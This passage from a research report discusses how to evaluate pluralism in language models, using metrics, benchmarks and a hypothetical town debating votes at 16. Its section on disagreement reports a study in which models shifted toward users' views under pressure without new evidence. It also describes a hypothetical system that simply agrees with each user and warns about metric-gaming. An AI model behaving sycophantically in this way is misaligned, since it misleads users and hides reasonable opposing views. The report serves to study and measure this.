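Lake and colleagues offer a more favourable account of why post-trained models give such similar answers. They first found that Llama 2 presented both sides of controversial questions more often after post-training, and that its answers to those questions grew from an average of 37 words to 412. To check whether post-training had removed anything useful, they took five responses from the pretrained model to each of 50 open-ended questions. GPT-4 rated how helpful each response was and how much of it the post-trained model's response covered. What the post-trained response left out was mostly unhelpful. They conclude that post-training filters many short answers and combines the useful parts into one longer answer.

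Later work shows that this explanation has limits. Many queries in *Artificial Hivemind* call for a single item, such as a metaphor or a motto, and a response with one metaphor cannot make up for the loss of the others. The explanation also concerns only one model and its pretrained version, so it does not account for the resemblance between models from different companies.

One long answer may also leave out some of what people think. Sourati and colleagues accept that a model can simulate more perspectives than any one person, but note that its range may still be narrower than a real group's. On OvertonBench, eight models' responses together covered far more viewpoints than a typical single response.

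A longer answer can help each reader and still leave a group worse informed. Suppose there are ten good reasons for or against letting 16-year-olds vote. One model gives each of a town's 100 residents two of these reasons at random, and another gives every resident the same six. Each resident gets three times as many reasons from the second model. But the first model almost certainly gives the town as a whole all ten, and residents can learn the ones they missed from one another. The second model gives nobody the other four, so residents can't learn new reasons by sharing its answers. If one of the six reasons rests on a false claim, every resident reads it.

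The loss would be smaller in a real town, because people also learn from other sources and ask their questions differently. It would be largest on an unfamiliar topic, where people have little knowledge of their own to add. If residents never talk to each other or combine their judgements, the longer answer is better for them.

### Testing whether AI makes a group more accurate

An evaluator needs questions whose answers are known or will be known by the end of the study, such as what the turnout will be at the next election. Whether 16-year-olds should vote doesn't qualify, although it may depend on questions that do.

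The researchers would randomly assign groups of, say, five people to one of four conditions: no AI, the same model for everyone, a different model for each member, or the same model for everyone, but only after each person has written down an estimate. Each person would answer every question with an estimate, and the researchers would average the estimates within each group. For each condition, they would report the average error of individuals, the correlation between members' errors, and the error of the group's average. If the shared model improves individuals' estimates but makes the group's average worse, the group has the same problem as the three councillors who all answered 60.

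A low error correlation is not enough by itself, because people who guess at random also make independent errors. The researchers also need many questions. With 100 questions, a correlation near zero has a margin of error of about 0.2, which matters a great deal for a large group. By the formula for n_eff, 50 sources are worth 50 independent ones if the correlation is 0, but fewer than five if it is 0.2.

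For brainstorming, the evaluator would count the distinct ideas across all users, after merging those that differ only in wording. If 100 people submit five ideas each and 60 distinct ideas remain, the group has 60 ideas to choose from, not 500. The evaluator also has to check whether the ideas are good, because a set of useless ideas can be just as varied. The best way to check is to use a task on which ideas can succeed or fail, such as finding the fault in a machine, because the evaluator can then see whether anyone in the group found a working solution.

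## How the cases compare: what each aim needs in data, metrics and design

A brainstorming test counts ideas across a hundred users, while OvertonBench scores one answer at a time, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other. To see how far the scores can diverge, suppose the imaginary town asks three AI systems the question about votes at 16.

### Three systems, scored several ways

System 1 always argues for "yes". System 2 sets out all three positions in every answer. System 3 gives one position per answer, in the same proportions as the residents, with "yes" in 60 per cent of answers, "no" in 30 per cent and "local elections only" in 10 per cent. All the scores below are hypothetical and follow from those shares.

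| Score | System 1: always yes | System 2: all three views | System 3: one view at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from public opinion (total variation) | 0.4 | Undefined | 0 |
| Coverage of one answer | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Coverage of one answer, weighted by group size | 0.60 | 1 | 0.46 on average |
| Coverage of five answers pooled | 1/3 | 1 | 0.74 on average |
| Chance that two answers present the same positions | 1 | 1 | 0.46 |

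System 2's distance from public opinion can't be calculated because it never picks an option. An evaluator could force it to choose, but would then be scoring an answer that residents don't normally see. The distance would be 0.4 if it always chose "yes" and 0.27 if it spread its choices evenly.

Its perfect coverage also depends on how the residents judge the answer. Those who want votes at 16 only in local elections might feel that it treats them as half-hearted supporters of "yes". Coverage would then fall to 2/3, and weighted coverage to 0.9.

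Weighted coverage produces an odd result for System 3, which mirrors the town perfectly but scores below the system that always argues for "yes". This happens whatever the shares are. If p_i is the share of residents who hold view i, a proportional system has an average weighted coverage of

Σ p_i² ≤ p_max Σ p_i = p_max

where p_max is the largest share. Always giving the most popular view scores p_max, so among systems that give one view per answer, none can beat it. A developer who trained such a system for weighted coverage would train the minority views out of it.

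Pooling has the opposite effect. Five answers from System 3 together contain 74 per cent of the views on average, but a resident who asks once still sees only one view. The last row of the table is a crude measure of how similar repeated answers are, which *Artificial Hivemind* also measured. By that measure, System 2 does as badly as System 1, although System 2 is the only one that shows every resident all three positions.

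None of these scores shows whether a system can argue for another position on request. For that, Wu and Bodhwani suggest comparing a model's answers with a group's real answers before and after someone asks the model to speak for that group:

Δ_g = D(P_0, P_H^g) − D(P_g, P_H^g)

Here D is a distance, P_0 is the model's default distribution of answers, P_g is its distribution when asked to answer as group g, and P_H^g is the group's own distribution. Suppose the town's older residents split 30, 60 and 10 per cent between "yes", "no" and "local elections only". System 1's default distribution is 0.7 away from theirs. When asked to answer as an older resident, it answers "no" every time, which is 0.4 away. The improvement, Δ, is 0.3, but the system now attributes a single opinion to the group when four in ten of its members don't hold it. An evaluator has to report the remaining distance as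 well as the improvement.

### What the text leaves open

Metrics computed on a system's outputs can't measure how those outputs affect readers. Suppose every resident of two towns receives the same answer from System 2. In one town, people read the whole answer and argue about it with each other. In the other, they read only the paragraph they agree with. Afterwards, only the residents of the first town can explain their opponents' reasons, but every output metric has the same value in both towns because the text is the same. Output metrics also can't show whether people changed their minds or whether the council reached a good decision.

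The scores may not even rank the systems correctly for understanding. An opponent of votes at 16 might learn more about the other side from System 1, which spends its whole answer on the case for "yes", than from System 2, which gives that case a third of its answer. A supporter would learn nothing about opponents from System 1. To test which system improves understanding more, the evaluator has to ask residents to write the case they reject without the text in front of them.

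The other aims also need data from people. Persuasion requires their opinions before and after, and voice requires residents' own ratings. A group decision requires data on who accepts the outcome or how close the council's turnout estimate came to the real figure.

### Requirements for each aim

The table places each case by what it measures, which sometimes differs from its stated purpose.

| | Understanding | Persuasion | Voice | Collective decision-making |
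|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tested | One reader, without the text | One person's opinion, before and after | One answer, or many answers if the target is proportional | A whole group |
| Reference population | Holders of the view the reader rejects | The users, plus whoever sets the standard, such as participants in a Deliberative Poll | Everyone the answers should represent | The group's members and the people its decision affects |
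| Output metric | Coverage and validity, counting reasons | Difference between answers to opposite requests; false claims on each side | Distance from a survey; coverage predicted by an LLM judge | Correlation between errors; number of distinct ideas |
| Effect metric | Ratings of readers' imitations against genuine statements | Change in opinion compared with a control group | Share of groups whose members feel represented | Endorsement by starting side; error of the group's estimate |
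| Data needed | Readers' own writing, blind judges, a control group, a later retest | Opinions before and after, fact-checks, a standard declared in advance | Views and ratings from enough members of every group | Private opinions collected first; a real decision or a question with a known answer |
| How to score well and fail | List every view in an answer nobody remembers | Write equally good essays for both sides, when each user reads only one | Satisfy the largest group, or match the total while misrepresenting the groups | Agree on a vague sentence, or share the same mistake |
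| Cases | Ideological Turing Test | DeliberationBench; neutrality tests | OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA; OvertonBench; generative social choice; PARETO (nearest fit) | Habermas Machine; *Artificial Hivemind* (indirectly) |

The Ideological Turing Test measures how well a person understands an opposing view. A further experiment is needed to find out whether AI text improves that understanding.

DeliberationBench, despite its name, tests individuals rather than groups. Their average support for policies shifted in a similar pattern to support in Deliberative Polls. Anthropic says it wants to help users form their own judgements, which is close to the understanding aim. But its neutrality test compares two answers that the same user would rarely see together, so a model can score well while giving many one-sided answers.

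OpinionQA was introduced as a probe, but using it as a target rewards models for expressing views in proportion to how many people hold them. OvertonBench scores a response by whether people find their own view in it, though its stated purpose sounds more like serving the reader. Poole-Dayan et al. say it tests whether a response represents "the full spectrum of reasonable perspectives".

Generative social choice is meant to help groups choose, but in its main experiment people said how well a statement captured their opinion, which is evidence of voice. PARETO measures approval, which is more relevant to trust than to any of the four aims.

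The Habermas Machine experiments measured endorsement and agreement within groups, which fits their purpose. *Artificial Hivemind* measures how similar texts are to each other, which is only loosely related to group decisions.

The voice column also has the easiest shortcut, which is to use an LLM judge instead of participants. Fu and colleagues scored their trained model on the OvertonBench questions this way, so no participant read the new responses. This is sensible for comparing versions during development, but a developer could raise the predicted ratings without making anyone feel better represented. Poole-Dayan and colleagues offer their own automated judge as a practical proxy for human assessment, not a replacement.

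### Which aims researchers test

Under the name of pluralistic alignment, researchers mostly test how faithfully models reproduce people's views. In the survey by Wu and Bodhwani, which covers work public by 14 October 2026, the 29 papers that passed the strict coding produced 38 assignments:

| | Overton | Steerable | Distributional |
|---|---|---|---|
| All qualifying papers | 4 | 16 | 18 |
| Peer-reviewed papers only | 2 | 10 | 12 |

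The four Overton papers are OvertonBench, PLURALEVAL, the training method by Fu and colleagues, and the comparison of human and AI creative writing by Yang and colleagues. Yang and colleagues call their work distributional, but Wu and Bodhwani reclassified it as Overton because it measures which human responses the models can produce, rather than how often they produce them. Without that decision, there would be only three Overton papers. No second coder classified the papers, so the survey has no measure of agreement between coders.

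All four papers also treat the population as a single group, without examining whether, for example, younger and older people consider different positions defensible. Wu and Bodhwani propose a benchmark that would put the same question to several well-sampled groups and record which viewpoints each group accepts as reasonable. In the town, it might show that 16-year-olds find "local elections only" insulting, while their parents consider it the obvious compromise.

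The imbalance may come partly from the available data. Pew and the World Values Survey have already collected the percentages that a distributional test needs, and many steerable tests use the same surveys. An Overton test needs a list of viewpoints, and researchers have to ask people which ones they hold or accept. Wu and Bodhwani do not test this explanation.

The survey's counts are less informative about the four aims, because the three forms of pluralism describe outputs. A model can satisfy any of them without anyone finding out what a reader learned, believed or decided. Systems that seek consensus or improve the outcome for the worst-served group fall outside the three forms. Of the cases in the table of requirements, only OvertonBench, OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA appear in the survey's bibliography, partly because its search terms, such as "group preference" and "distributional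 alignment", would miss much research on persuasion or deliberation. The survey suggests that a developer who looks up how to evaluate pluralism will mainly find tests relevant to voice, and few that involve readers, but it does not show that nobody tests the other aims.

Wu and Bodhwani find limited evidence that designing for pluralism improves real-world outcomes. They want studies of deployed systems to measure whether users can discover minority views, whether they feel represented, and whether they make better decisions.

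### How a model handles disagreement

Suppose a fourth system guesses each resident's position from the way they phrase the question, and agrees with it. Supporters of votes at 16 get "yes", opponents get "no", and the rest get "local elections only", so no resident reads an argument for another position. Taken together, the answers still match public opinion, so the distance is 0. If residents rate the answer they received, weighted coverage is 1, because everyone finds their own view in it.

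Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that chat models tend towards this behaviour and that the usual forms of pluralism cannot detect it. They attribute the problem to training, because people often prefer responses that agree with them, reward models learn that preference, and further training amplifies it. Drawing on political philosophers such as Isaiah Berlin and John Rawls, they argue that pluralism is mainly about how people handle disagreement with one another, and that a set of answers given to different users is the wrong place to look for it.

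The mathematical part of the argument is simple. If P(v) is the share of users who express view v, the overall share of answers that take position y is

P(y) = Σ P(v) P(y | v)

The left side can match public opinion exactly even when every P(y | v) on the right describes a model that agrees with its user. A score that averages over users can't detect this, but distributions can still reveal it if an evaluator measures P(y | v) by keeping the question fixed and changing the information the model has about the user. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues did this and found that answers moved towards the user's stated ideology. Mundada and colleagues found that coverage fell once a user revealed a belief. Such tests don't show why a model changes its position during a conversation, which an evaluator can judge only by reading consecutive replies.

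Vishwarupe and colleagues look for three behaviours, which they derive from the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation. In "scoping", the model makes clear that a view is one among several. In "signalling", it names the conflict between the user's view and other reasonable views or the evidence. In "repair", it changes its position only for a reason, such as a new argument, and not because the user insists. Their Pluralistic Repair Score is

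PRS = (1/|T|) Σ S_t G_t R_t

T is the set of moments at which a user has made a contestable claim and then pressed the model without offering new evidence. S_t is 1 if the reply shows scoping and 0 if it does not, and G_t is scored the same way for signalling. R_t is 1 if the model holds its position and justifies it or changes it for a good reason, 0.5 if the reasons are mixed, and 0 if the model simply gives in. The formula multiplies the three, so a reply with a 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

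For example, a resident says that 16-year-olds are children and should not vote. The model answers that many people share this view and that others point to the taxes some teenagers pay. The resident tells it to stop hedging and agree. If the model then says the resident is right, it scores 0, even though the conversation contains both positions. It scores 1 if it says that the disagreement is real, gives the strongest reason on the other side and explains why the resident's insistence has not changed its assessment.

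To try out the score, Vishwarupe and colleagues wrote 198 such exchanges on health, money, politics, relationships, work and disputed facts. They ran all 198 on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 of them on GPT-4o, and three outside annotators coded the replies.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that moved towards the user's view | 73.2% | 81.4% |
| Changes of position made for good reasons | 18.4% | 11.2% |
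| Average score | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Sonnet 4.5 scored highest on disputed facts, at 0.34, and lowest on relationships, at 0.14. Models may resist pressure better when they can cite evidence. Both models are well behind today's best, so the figures are more useful as a demonstration than as a guide to current chatbots. Averaging the three components instead of multiplying them would have raised Sonnet's overall score from 0.21 to 0.34.

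Some movement towards the user was probably right, since the user's claim was broadly correct in a third of the exchanges. A more serious problem with the design is that the user, by definition, offers no new evidence, so a model that changes its position for a "good reason" has to supply the reason itself. The annotators cannot tell whether that reason caused the change or only justified it afterwards. The score also cannot detect a model that never changes its position, because such a model gets full marks if it acknowledges the disagreement and justifies itself. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend further tests in which the user presents decisive new evidence and the model should change its position.

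The paper also notes that somebody has to decide what counts as a good reason, and that a rubric written by academics may accept a citation but dismiss an appeal to lived experience or oral tradition. It suggests reporting a range of scores from different judges, stating whose standards the rubric follows, or choosing judges who resemble the users. It warns developers not to train directly for the score, because a model could learn to add "some say X, others say Y" to everything. The annotators' rules put doubtful cases in the lowest category, so the published scores are probably too low.

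The score could help an evaluator find models that hide other viewpoints from users, which matters for both understanding and fair persuasion. But it still measures only the model's output, not whether a user who met polite resistance learned anything from it or kept reading.

*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (Ratto, Moturu and Silver, 2026) extends the idea from conversations to systems that act on people's behalf. Its example is a patient with worsening chronic pain who faces a six-week wait for a specialist and cannot afford more time off work. The system would have a clinical role, a patient-advocate role and an institutional role respond to one another's arguments instead of listing opinions, then apply an explicit rule, such as giving priority to clinical risk. The patient would receive a single recommendation, and an auditor could inspect which roles took part and how the system settled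 their conflict. Ratto and colleagues have not tested the design, and the patient advocate is still a language model, so a clear record would not prove that patients accept what the advocate says for them.

Some evidence suggests that the decision process needs to be checked separately from the outputs. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how closely models followed organisations' ways of making decisions. In one domain, models that differed greatly on this measure produced similarly accurate outputs. An evaluator looking only at those outputs would not have known which organisation's values a model was applying.

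### Where designs conflict and where they fit together

Sorensen and colleagues say in their roadmap that Overton pluralism "may be at odds with" distributional pluralism and that one model may be unable to satisfy every definition of pluralism. The two clearly conflict on a single prompt, because an answer that always contains all three of the town's positions cannot also be "yes" 60 per cent of the time.

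The conflict is weaker across different prompts. A model could give a resident all three positions, argue for one when asked, and return single answers in the right proportions when a researcher runs a simulated survey. Models tend to lose the last of these abilities in post-training, as Lake and colleagues found with Llama 2. Developers can also keep a pretrained version for simulations, because pretrained models already reflect the opinions in their training data to some extent, as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

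A single answer can combine coverage with information about public opinion by presenting every view and saying how many people hold it. Sorensen and colleagues suggested this in 2024 as a remedy for false balance, but warned that models struggled to state such figures. Claude Opus 4.6 later estimated survey proportions with about half the error of assuming an even split, but its figures still need checking against a real survey.

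Restricting what a model may say limits how closely it can match public opinion. Suppose 5 per cent of a town want to take the vote away from a religious minority, and the developer bars the model from arguing for that. Even if the model matches everyone else perfectly, its distance from the town's opinion will be at least 0.05. The restriction may be justified despite this gap, but Wu and Bodhwani ask developers to report what they exclude, who decided it, and whether the rule silences some groups more than others.

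The aim of understanding conflicts with one standard of fair persuasion, that a model should leave people's opinions unchanged, because people who learn the best case for another view will sometimes adopt it. In the experiment by Gamba and colleagues, students who wrote in support of the opposite side moved towards it by almost a point on a five-point scale. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* argues that changing one's view because of accurate information seems beneficial, and that rewarding models for keeping opinions fixed could work against this. A standard based on how people change their minds, such as a Deliberative Poll, is compatible with the aim of understanding.

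An answer can give a reader less voice when it includes other people's views. In PARETO, readers praised balanced answers for expressing their own view half as often as they praised one-sided ones for this. *Coordinates of Capability* treats a similar tension between coverage and perceived neutrality as established, but the correlation behind it comes from seven models. Voice also conflicts with a group's need to act. On the Habermolt website, statements specific enough to carry out represented fewer users, according to both LLM judges.

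A long answer with every view may be best for each reader, but if everyone reads the same one before forming a judgement, they share its errors and omissions, which can make the group less accurate. The town could avoid much of this conflict by asking residents to write down their opinions, reasons and turnout estimates before they consult any AI. It could then show them an answer with all three positions and the share of residents behind each, let them request the strongest case against their own view, and only afterwards help them draft a joint statement. Each stage serves a different aim and needs its own test, and the initial private notes would provide a baseline for all of them.

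### The order of choices

An evaluator has to choose the aim first, because every later choice depends on it. Suppose the council plans a referendum on votes at 16 and wants residents to understand one another's reasons before they vote.

The evaluator next chooses the population to sample. When the aim is understanding, people who hold each view need to judge whether others have described it properly. Only one resident in ten wants votes at 16 in local elections alone, so finding 20 of them in a random sample takes about 200 residents. The sample should include 16- and 17-year-olds, who may be unable to vote in the referendum but have their own reasons for their views. A national survey would not work, even if its percentages matched the town's.

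The evaluator then chooses what unit to score, based on how residents use the model. If residents usually ask one question and leave, the evaluator should score each answer separately instead of pooling several. If they tend to argue with the model, the evaluator should score whole conversations, including some in which the resident reveals a position and insists on it.

The council should choose a metric only at this point. Coverage and validity checks can screen out, with little effort, versions of the answer that omit a position or invent one. The main measure would compare residents' imitations of a view they reject with genuine statements of it. *Coordinates of Capability* proposes separate measures for a model's central position, the span of its outputs and its coverage. The council should likewise keep its scores separate, since a high total could hide a missing viewpoint.

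The last step is to check whether coverage, which is easier to measure, predicts the effect on readers. Suppose three versions of the answer have coverage of 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and their readers' imitations fall short of genuine statements by 0.70, 0.45 and 0.50 points. The version with the lowest coverage also had the worst result. But the version with full coverage taught residents no more than the one that covered two positions, perhaps because it was longer, so the council should not use coverage to choose between those two. The evaluator should also ask readers how many residents hold each view, and whether their own opinion changed. The evaluator should repeat the check when the developer changes the model, especially if the developer has begun to train for coverage.
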